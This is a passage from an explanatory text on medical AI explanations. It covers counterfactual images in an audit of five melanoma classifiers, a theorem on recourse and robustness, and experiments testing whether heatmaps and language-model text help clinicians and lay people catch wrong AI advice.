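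SMILE still explains each modality separately. For the infection patient, it would select the opacity and the blood marker whether or not the model was additive. It must also select its required number of features from a radiograph that contributes nothing, so a doctor could still believe the image had confirmed the diagnosis.

An additive model avoids the artefact problem more directly, because each modality's contribution stays the same whatever the other modalities contain. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) recommends training the strongest possible additive model alongside the more complex one and comparing their performance. If the additive model is as accurate, a developer can use it and show the two contributions separately. These contributions should add up on the scale the clinician sees, or the display should include the predicted risk without each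 modality.

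## Counterfactual explanations of skin-lesion classifiers

A dermatologist checking a mole for melanoma considers how dark it is, how many colours it has and what pattern its pigment forms. These features all occupy the same patch of skin, so a heatmap that marks the patch doesn't show which of them affected a classifier's output. A doctor can see this by comparing the original image with a counterfactual image, a version of it altered so that the classifier gives a different answer.

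### How the software makes the second image

Searching for the smallest change in the pixels themselves tends to produce adversarial perturbations, which nobody can see. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, avoid this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. They designed the method for chest radiographs, but the steps would be the same for skin:

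1. The encoder *E* compresses the image *x* into a list of numbers, *z* = *E*(*x*). Their list has 4,608 numbers.
2. The software calculates how the classifier's output *f* would respond to a small change in each number, and shifts the whole list accordingly:

$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

3. The decoder *D* turns the shifted list back into an image. A negative λ lowers the prediction and a positive λ raises it, so the software adjusts λ until the output has changed enough.

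Because the decoder has learned to generate radiographs, it tends to change shapes and shading instead of scattered pixels. When the list was too long, the changes were spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease, but the decoder lost small structures such as ribs when the list was too short.

The best-known audit of melanoma classifiers used a more elaborate method, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It trains a generator network that takes an image and a target range for the classifier's output, such as 0 to 0.1, and returns an altered image. The classifier stays fixed. Training rewards the generator for reaching the target, producing images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and making changes that it can reverse to recover the original. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar design for chest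 radiographs and eye photographs.

The requirement to recover the original keeps the two images similar, but how similar depends on the weight given to this requirement in training. The auditors reduced this weight from the recommended 100 to 3 so that a person could see the differences. Their counterfactuals are therefore realistic images with a different prediction, but not necessarily the ones closest to the originals.

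### The audit of five melanoma classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, 2023). An earlier version was titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. DeGrave had also led the COVID-19 shortcut study.

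Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps for the public. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a prominent academic classifier. ModelDerm was the 2018 version of an academic system that later gained approval in Europe, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller copy of the winning entry in a 2020 competition. None performed satisfactorily on 282 images that were not public when the classifiers were built. The results come from these older systems and may not hold for current products.

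The researchers used one collection of dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and one of ordinary photographs. They trained a separate generator for each classifier and collection, ten in all, and each took between a week and a month.

For every lesion, the generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) gives an example from Scanoma, which used a threshold of 0.50. The original lesion scored 0.82, the benign version 0.08, and the malignant version 0.94. The benign version had lighter pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin. Comparing the two generated versions with each other is safer than comparing one with the original, because any side effect of the generator should appear in both.

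Two dermatologists first discarded images with visible artefacts. For each remaining pair, they judged which image looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they noticed, without knowing which classifier the pair came from or which image was the "malignant" version. This blinding was important because they might otherwise have looked for textbook signs of melanoma in the "malignant" image. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, which the researchers grouped into a list of features for the later pairs.

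| Feature | Effect on the classifiers' output | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards melanoma, mostly for SIIM-ISIC | Sign of melanoma |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma | No established use |
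| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs | No established use |
| More prominent skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |

The medically sensible features were the most common. For every classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in the lesion's darkness in most pairs. The direction of this effect was the same for every classifier except ModelDerm, which had never trained on dermoscopic images. Some of the other features are harder to judge. Skin grooves, for example, may indicate the patient's age or the part of the body, so they could carry some information about risk. Pinkness, which differed in 42 per cent of the SIIM-ISIC dermoscopic pairs, probably reflects the lighting or the camera.

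The audit also helped explain individual errors. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it. It classified another benign lesion as malignant partly because it lacked prominent skin grooves, a reason that is much harder to defend.

A classifier's agreement with dermatologists was a poor indicator of its accuracy. Scanoma agreed most closely with them about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

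### Checking the findings

The pairs often differed in several ways at once, so DeGrave and colleagues could not determine any single feature's effect from the dermatologists' notes. To test colour alone, they shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's scores.

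This is strong evidence for the effect of colour, but the researchers could not repeat the test for most other features. They had no reliable way to add a pigment network, for instance, without altering anything else. When they retrained a generator, the same features varied again, which makes an accident of training unlikely but doesn't rule out a bias that all the generators share. DeGrave's thesis is rightly more cautious on this point than the preprint, which stated that some classifiers base their decisions partly on irregular pigment networks. The thesis reports only that the classifiers' counterfactuals displayed these networks.

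The most worrying finding, though also the least certain, is that darker surrounding skin in ordinary photographs was consistently associated with a malignant prediction. This occurred most often with SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generator may not have separated skin tone from lighting, so the images do not show which one affected the predictions. Even a classifier that responds only to lighting could give different results for patients with different skin tones, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately than light skin.

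### What a heatmap would have missed

A heatmap couldn't separate overlapping features, locate a pink tint that covers the whole image, or show that the same tint raises one classifier's score and lowers another's. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, argues similarly in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that heatmaps are sufficient for many uses but unsuited to dermatology, where the relevant features overlap and differ in texture and tone.

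DeGrave and colleagues did not ask dermatologists to annotate heatmaps in the same way, so they inferred this advantage rather than measuring it. The argument is convincing for colour and texture. For something with a clear location, such as a letter on a radiograph, a heatmap may be enough to raise suspicion. The audit also needed two specialists and thousands of responses, and a doctor who sees one pair of images for one patient learns much less.

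### Radiologists' confidence in right and wrong predictions

Cohen and colleagues compared counterfactuals with heatmaps. Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, reviewed 240 chest radiographs that a classifier had labelled with one of six findings. Half of the labels were false positives. The radiologists saw each radiograph once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with a counterfactual, shown as a looping video in which the feature behind the prediction gradually faded. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

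For correct predictions, confidence was 0.15 points higher with the counterfactual (*p* = 0.01). For false positives, it was 0.04 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.57). A good explanation should lower confidence in a wrong prediction. Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for the false positives, and they say the results raise concerns about overconfidence, although some of the reference labels may have been wrong. The counterfactuals widened the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions by only 0.11 points. The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

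*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports better results for two findings. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false positives. For atelectasis, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin to deliver drugs, for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking, which made the error obvious. These examples are encouraging, but each comparison used only 20 correct and 20 incorrect predictions.

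### Side effects and impossible patients

A generator can change features that don't affect the classifier's prediction. In the original version of Progressive Exaggeration, the discriminator compared each generated image with real images to which the classifier had assigned the target prediction. If photographs of malignant lesions included a ruler more often, training would favor adding rulers to the malignant versions, even if rulers had no effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues removed this bias from training by comparing the generated images with real images of every kind.

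Cohen and colleagues found that compressing and rebuilding a radiograph with an autoencoder, without any shift, lowered the predicted probability of a finding by an average of 0.12 when the patient had the finding and 0.04 when the patient did not. Some of the difference between a patient's own radiograph and the counterfactual may therefore come from the rebuilding.

When a counterfactual changes laboratory values, the usual danger is that it describes an impossible patient, such as one with a normal haemoglobin and a low haematocrit. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) therefore calls for counterfactuals that are physiologically plausible and preserve legitimate correlations. That is reasonable, but if the software raises both values together to keep the patient plausible, the clinician can no longer see which of the two the model used.

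Comparing counterfactual changes with known disease can show whether they are medically realistic. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, describes a method that adds disease patterns to brain MRI or removes them, and reports that these patterns correlated highly with the true ones. This is good evidence of plausibility but weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a classifier may also use something other than the disease.

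### Equally close answers

For the infection patient, removing either finding lowers the risk to 0.15, so if software displays only one of these counterfactuals, the choice is arbitrary and hidden from the clinician. Generated images have the same problem. Scanoma's benign version had both a lighter lesion and fewer spots around it, so we can't tell whether the lighter lesion alone would have been enough for a benign classification.

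*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that an attribution method cannot always be both recourse-sensitive and robust. Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a better output from the model. An attribution is recourse-sensitive if it points towards such a change whenever one is within the person's reach, and robust if a small change in the input never causes a sudden jump in the attribution. For any goal that depends only on the model's outputs and that a person has not already met, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can have both properties.

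The conflict appears in a hypothetical model that predicts how badly calcium will interfere with a thyroid tablet, based on the number of hours between them. Interference is greatest when the patient takes both together, and acceptable when the tablets are at least four hours apart, in either order. The patient can move the thyroid tablet by up to five hours. The attribution is one signed number, where positive means "take it later" and negative means "take it earlier".

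A patient who takes the thyroid tablet two hours after the calcium has to take it later, because moving it to four hours before the calcium would shift it by six hours. A patient who takes it two hours before the calcium has to take it earlier. If the number changes smoothly between these two cases, it must pass through zero, and a patient at that point gets no advice even though a workable change exists.

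Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it is available, so they cannot also be robust. For example, a patient who takes a thyroid tablet one minute after calcium is advised to take it four hours after, while a patient who takes it one minute before is advised to take it four hours before. Smooth methods such as SmoothGrad are robust but can fail to provide recourse, because they can give a score of zero where a change in either direction would help.

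The theorem doesn't apply to every model, but Fokkema and colleagues show that the conflict already arises for the simple curve *x*². They discuss several ways around it:

- **Ignore the ties.** Exact ties are rare, but everyone close to one can still get unstable advice.
- **Use a very simple model.** With a linear model and a yes/no outcome, the nearest acceptable input is always unique. Fokkema and colleagues consider this too restrictive for most purposes.
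- **Describe the input differently.** If the tablet model used only the length of the gap and ignored the order, "widen the gap" would be correct for every patient who needs to change.
- **Give several answers.** The software could list both four hours before and four hours after.

The last option seems the most useful for clinical displays. For the infection patient, it would mean showing both counterfactuals.

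### Lowering cholesterol by 40 mg/dL

Recourse in this theorem means changing the model's output, which is what a loan applicant wants, but a patient wants to avoid the disease. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily these two goals are confused. In a pilot study, ten clinicians reviewed three patients using several kinds of explanation of a heart-disease model. The counterfactual statements included "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%".

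The clinicians gave the counterfactuals an average of 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.5 for a SHAP chart of the most important inputs overall and 3.1 for LIME. Their feedback included the comment "I can tell the patient what to change".

The statement describes what happens when someone lowers the cholesterol value in the record, leaves every other input alone and reruns the model, so it does not justify that advice. Hossain and colleagues refer more accurately to a reduction in "predicted risk" in their methods, but the example for clinicians omits "predicted".

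Suppose the model's output falls from 20 to 17 per cent, a relative reduction of 15 per cent. If people with high cholesterol in the training data also smoked more, and the model had no input for smoking, part of that fall would reflect smoking. A drug that lowered cholesterol would not remove that part of the risk. A change of diet might also lower the patient's weight and blood pressure, which the calculation holds fixed. The size of the claimed benefit is also unclear, because "15%" could mean a drop from 20 to 5 per cent.

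The Cleveland dataset, the main one in the study, adds another difficulty because its 303 records are labelled by whether the patient already had heart disease. A model trained on them estimates the probability that disease was present at the examination, and a later fall in cholesterol cannot change whether it was. Trials have shown that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks, so the advice may well be good, but the 15 per cent figure does not come from those trials.

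Realistic images can lead to the same mistake. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) generated counterfactual images of the retina with classifier-guided diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise. In a user study, eye specialists could hardly distinguish these images from real ones. The paper suggests showing people with diabetic eye disease how their retina might look after good or poor blood sugar control.

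Such pictures might motivate patients, but a retinal image that a classifier scores as healthier does not predict how better blood sugar control would change that patient's eye. To test whether the images can predict such changes, researchers would have to compare them with later scans of the same patients.

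## Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors

An explanation protects patients from a faulty model only if clinicians who see the explanation reject more of the model's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. The smaller studies of radiologists and neurosurgeons described so far found little sign of this. Larger experiments have tested for it directly by giving people advice the researchers knew was wrong.

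### A trial with deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. In this condition, the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide from it. Each case was a vignette, a written summary with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For every patient, the clinicians judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD was a cause.

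Every clinician first saw two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one. The clinicians were randomly split into 226 who also saw heatmaps and 231 who did not.

Each participant encountered one of three biases. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the biased model always gave a high likelihood of:

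- pneumonia, if the patient was 80 or older
- heart failure, if the patient's body mass index was 30 or higher
- COPD, if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the radiograph

Its predictions for the other two diagnoses were the standard ones.

The heatmaps made these faults visible. For a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap coloured the lung, while the age-biased model's heatmap coloured bones. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that the researchers had trained the age-biased model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the weight-biased model's heatmap marked body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the faults obvious and had expected participants to notice them.

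| AI assistance | Accuracy | Change from 73.0% without AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The 73.0 per cent figure has an interval of 68.3 to 77.8. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is slightly too strong, because heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the loss or made it worse. With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points to the benefit of the prediction alone, which could also be due to chance.

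The harm was larger than the table suggests, because the model was biased on only one of the three diagnoses. If clinicians did as well on the other two as they did without AI, their accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by about 34 points (3 × 11.3). Most of the fall was in specificity, according to The Hospitalist. Clinicians diagnosed diseases that patients did not have, as expected with a model that overpredicts them.

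One possible reason is that participants did not know what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7 per cent of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6 per cent had used clinical decision support before. Training might have helped, but the trial did not test it.

Clinicians also have good reason to accept a prediction even when its heatmap looks wrong, since accurate models can produce badly placed heatmaps, as the chest radiograph network did for tubes and pacemakers. A clinician who sees coloured collarbones may reasonably blame the heatmap instead of the prediction. Jin and colleagues wanted explanations that look odd when the model is wrong. The explanations in this trial did, but clinicians still did not reliably reject the advice.

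### Agreement is not correct reliance

An explanation can improve average accuracy and still make AI errors harder to catch. Suppose a model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians who don't follow it use their own judgement, which is right half the time:

| Explanation | Clinicians follow correct advice | Clinicians follow wrong advice | Correct decisions out of 100 | AI errors corrected out of 20 |
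|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 65 | 5 |
| Persuasive | 80% | 80% | 74 | 2 |
| Informative | 80% | 20% | 80 | 8 |

The persuasive explanation makes clinicians agree with the model more often, whether or not the model is right. Because most of its advice is good, correct decisions rise from 65 to 74, but clinicians correct only two of the model's 20 errors instead of five. If the model were right for only 40 patients, the same explanation would reduce correct decisions from 45 to 42.

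To distinguish informative explanations from persuasive ones, researchers have to report results separately for correct and wrong advice. Reporting only average accuracy doesn't show the difference, and neither does asking participants whether they found the explanation convincing.

### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations helped 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians catch AI errors. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*.

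The lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether the lesion in each was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. All participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence. One group saw nothing more, and the others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label as the prediction, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that can process images.

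| What lay people saw | Overall change in accuracy, in points | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, so lay people responded to all of them as they would to a persuasive explanation. The text did more harm than the prediction alone, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the same main result for the published version, with a gain of about 13 per cent from correct advice and a loss of about 21 per cent from wrong advice.

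The text misled people even though it rarely described signs that were absent. It often cited ambiguous signs instead. For one atypical mole that the AI had called a melanoma, it cited the mismatch between the two halves, a standard warning sign. GPT-4V was also justifying another network's prediction, so its text could not be a faithful account of how that network had reached it. When the AI was right, participants trusted the text more than heatmaps or similar images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor.

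The overall gains depend on the error rate that the researchers chose. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the average change with language-model text is

$$13.4\,(1-e)-21.1\,e$$

which is positive as long as the AI is wrong less than 39 per cent of the time. With the prediction alone, the limit is 37 per cent. So if people behaved the same way at other error rates, the text would give lay users a higher average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI was accurate enough to help them at all. That counts in favour of the text, despite the losses in the last column.

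Average accuracy treats a missed melanoma and an unnecessary doctor's visit as equally bad. Most of the overall improvement of 6.1 points came from recognising moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Half of the images showed moles, so accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point. A patient whose priority is to avoid missing a cancer would therefore benefit much less than the average suggests.

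### Why the physicians appeared resistant

The physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of 34 skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma, and typed in up to three diagnoses for each case. Their first diagnosis was correct 11.5 per cent of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised that figure by 21.5 percentage points.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases, so the overall gain implies an improvement of roughly 27 percentage points in those cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians benefit from good advice and resist bad advice.

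This conclusion is doubtful because the physicians' accuracy was already so low that bad advice could hardly reduce it. A doctor who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice but is no less accurate. Lay people chose between two answers and started at 69.7 per cent accuracy, so following bad advice often turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if all their correct answers were on cases that the AI also got right. A doctor who ignored the AI completely could easily meet this definition. A doctor with an accuracy of 11.5 per cent has a probability of 0.885² = 0.78 of getting two cases in a row wrong, compared with 0.09 for a lay person with an accuracy of 69.7 per cent.

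Better evidence comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task as the physicians at the same difficulty and were deferential more often. However, students who know less dermatology would also miss more cases without any AI. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. His data fit this, since deferential lay people started at 65.8 per cent and the others at 72.5 per cent. Part of that gap follows from how deference was defined, because weaker participants are more likely to miss both of the images that the AI got wrong.

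Explanations did not clearly improve physicians' accuracy more than the prediction alone did. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the language-model text, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). But the text did help physicians recognise which of their diagnoses to doubt. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI. Physicians who doubt a diagnosis can order a test or ask a dermatologist.

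### Advice before or after the first judgement

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. In the human-first groups, participants made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's and could revise their answer. In the AI-first groups, they saw the photograph and the advice together, gave an answer, then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

People who see the AI's advice first may anchor on it and look for signs that support it. Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, seeing its advice first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians. It also raised the share of lay people who were deferential by an average of 8.4 points, though this was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with language-model text.

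The evidence for this order effect is thin, though Columbia DBMI describes it as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice. There were eight combinations of order and explanation, and only about 19 physicians saw each one, so a 19-point difference corresponds to about four people. Overall accuracy after both rounds was nearly the same for the two orders.

Attribution may be more useful as a check on a finished judgement. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professional sleep scorers to each mark arousals in about twelve hours of recordings. Arousals are brief disturbances of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. A neural network helped the scorers either from the start or in reviewing their finished work, with or without explanations showing which recording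 channels had contributed most to each detection.

Assistance with explanations, when given as a later review, improved the detection of individual events by a median of about 30 per cent over assistance without them. Used this way, it also took longer, and most scorers preferred to have help from the start. Seven of the eight scorers would have adopted the version with explanations as it was or with few changes.

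This is one of the better results for attribution because professionals used attribution to do real work. The evidence is weaker, though, because the explained version also displayed the network's confidence and decision threshold, either of which could have produced the improvement. The scorers' answers were also compared with the clinical standard used to train the network, so scorers who adopted the network's scoring patterns would tend to do better on this measure.

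### Step-by-step text for radiologists

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from a 2026 experiment with 101 American radiologists, reported by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist saw 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They typed in a diagnosis either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output.

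| GPT-4 output | Cases GPT-4 got right, out of 20 | Radiologists' gain over no help, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 13 with the first, 16 with any | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked list by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3). The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, so the benefit was not limited to beginners.

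The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because GPT-4 produced a new diagnosis for each format. It got one more of the 20 cases right with step-by-step reasoning than with the single diagnosis. That would raise the accuracy of a radiologist who always follows the advice by 5 percentage points, which could account for a good part of the 7.2-point advantage. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage over the single diagnosis fell to 2.5 points. That adjustment may also remove some of the real benefit, since a useful explanation takes time to read.

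Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Higher average accuracy alone doesn't establish this, because accuracy would also rise if radiologists accepted more of the correct advice.

One of their examples shows how closely a radiologist may have to check such a text. A 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and widespread disease in her liver and bones. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye, but one of its supporting steps was faulty. The step, headed "Pathological Confirmation", cited the removal of the eye to obtain tissue, although the case description contained no pathology result.

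### Other results in favour of explanations

Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest radiographs. By Kraft and colleagues' account, radiologists who saw local explanations, based on features of the patient's own image, were more accurate and more receptive to the advice than those who saw global explanations, based on typical examples. This suggests that marking the patient's image is a better way to explain a radiograph than showing prototypes. But greater receptivity helps only when the advice is good, and the radiologists were largely unaware that the explanation had influenced them, which would make it hard for them to correct for it.

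*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found its benefit using only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, and it acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance. The result therefore does not show whether the explanations were informative or just persuasive.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested explanations that used text and marked regions to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. These explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust compared with AI without explanations. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), also reports better accuracy. The accuracy gain is more important evidence than the increase in trust, which would be harmful if it extended to wrong predictions.

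Many of the available studies are weak. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In the study it considered most rigorous, 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactuals more than two attribution methods, but the participants were not medical experts.

### How much clinicians differ

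An average can also hide the fact that explanations make some clinicians perform worse. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They made their estimates first by eye, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images, in effect showing that the fetus resembled, for example, an earlier one at 30 weeks.

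Seeing the model's prediction reduced participants' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further change could be due to chance (*p* = 0.6), and practice could have contributed because everyone saw the explanations last. Some participants improved with explanations and others got worse. One agreed with the model on 49 per cent of images without explanations and 98 per cent with them, while another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Two agreed with the model every time, both with and without explanations.

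Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more (*r* = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). That correlation is encouraging, but it comes from only ten people. They gave their opinions after using the explanations, so a hospital could not use those opinions to choose in advance who should see them.

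Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by how far a clinician moved towards the model's estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a clinician first estimates 180 days, the model predicts 195 and the clinician settles on 190, the weight is 10/15, or about 0.67. Whether this reliance is appropriate depends on the true age. If the true age is 200 days, relying on the model was appropriate because its prediction was closer than the clinician's first estimate. If the true age is 182 days, the clinician relied on the model too much, since the first estimate was closer.

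By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 65.8 per cent of estimates without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, which is not a reliable difference. Participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, but their trust in the model did not. With explanations, they ignored a better model estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so these clinicians would have done better on average by accepting all its estimates.

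Automation bias was therefore not the main problem, perhaps because the model was so much more accurate. The task may also have affected how clinicians used the advice. Sonographers normally measure a fetus with the machine's tools, and Nicolson and colleagues note that nobody had trained these participants to judge fetal age by eye.

### The limits of vignettes

Most of these experiments gave clinicians only a few short cases, such as nine vignettes or 12 photographs, so they had little chance to learn how a model tends to behave. Clinicians who used the biased pneumonia model for months might notice that it predicted pneumonia in every patient over 80, but they might also get used to its advice and check it less. According to an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, time pressure on real wards is likely to compound automation bias, so vignettes may underestimate the problem.

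The researchers also chose how often the AI was wrong. In the respiratory failure trial, the biased model supplied half of the predictions, compared with one prediction in six for Xu's lay participants and none in the strep throat study. Frequent errors make a study more efficient, but they may also make participants more alert than they would be with a model that rarely fails. Jabbour's trial measured the harm from bias of a particular kind and frequency, so its result does not estimate how much harm a typical hospital model does.

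Vignettes leave out information and options that clinicians normally have. Xu's physicians saw a photograph without the patient's age or history, and could not examine the skin. A doctor on a ward can also repeat a test or wait to see whether the patient improves. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used a more realistic setting. Intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed the data and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs for six simulated patients with sepsis, while an experimenter played the nurse.

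None of these designs measures whether patients do better. Among the vignette studies, the respiratory failure trial described in MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* came closest, because it also recorded whether clinicians chose the right treatment from steroids, antibiotics and diuretics. It did not test whether those choices helped patients recover.

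A trial with real patients would have to be very large. If a model is wrong for one patient in ten and explanations let clinicians catch an extra tenth of those errors, they change the decision for one patient in 100. A trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group to detect a rise in correct decisions from 80 to 81 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.

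## Importance scores and clinical heuristics in sepsis and blood transfusion

Clinicians in these experiments mostly saw attributions as unmodified heatmaps or lists of scores. Developers can instead try to fit the explanation to the way doctors already reason, which is often by clinical heuristic, a rule of thumb that relies on a few signs and ignores the rest. *A fast and frugal algorithm to strengthen diagnosis and treatment decisions* describes such a rule for bacteria in the urine of patients with catheters. The rule specifies where to look for the next sign, when to stop looking, and what to decide then.

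### Three questions about chest pain

Doctors at a Michigan hospital had to decide whether to send patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit or an ordinary bed. According to *The power of simplicity*, they sent about 90 per cent to the unit, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, although only about 25 per cent needed to be there. One attempted solution was a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator for running a logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and converts the total into a probability. This method allocated patients better than the doctors did, but the doctors disliked using a tool they did not understand.

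Green and Mehr (1997) replaced it with a decision tree that asks at most three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram (ECG) show a certain change in the ST segment, one part of the heartbeat trace? If so, the patient goes to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the chief complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed.
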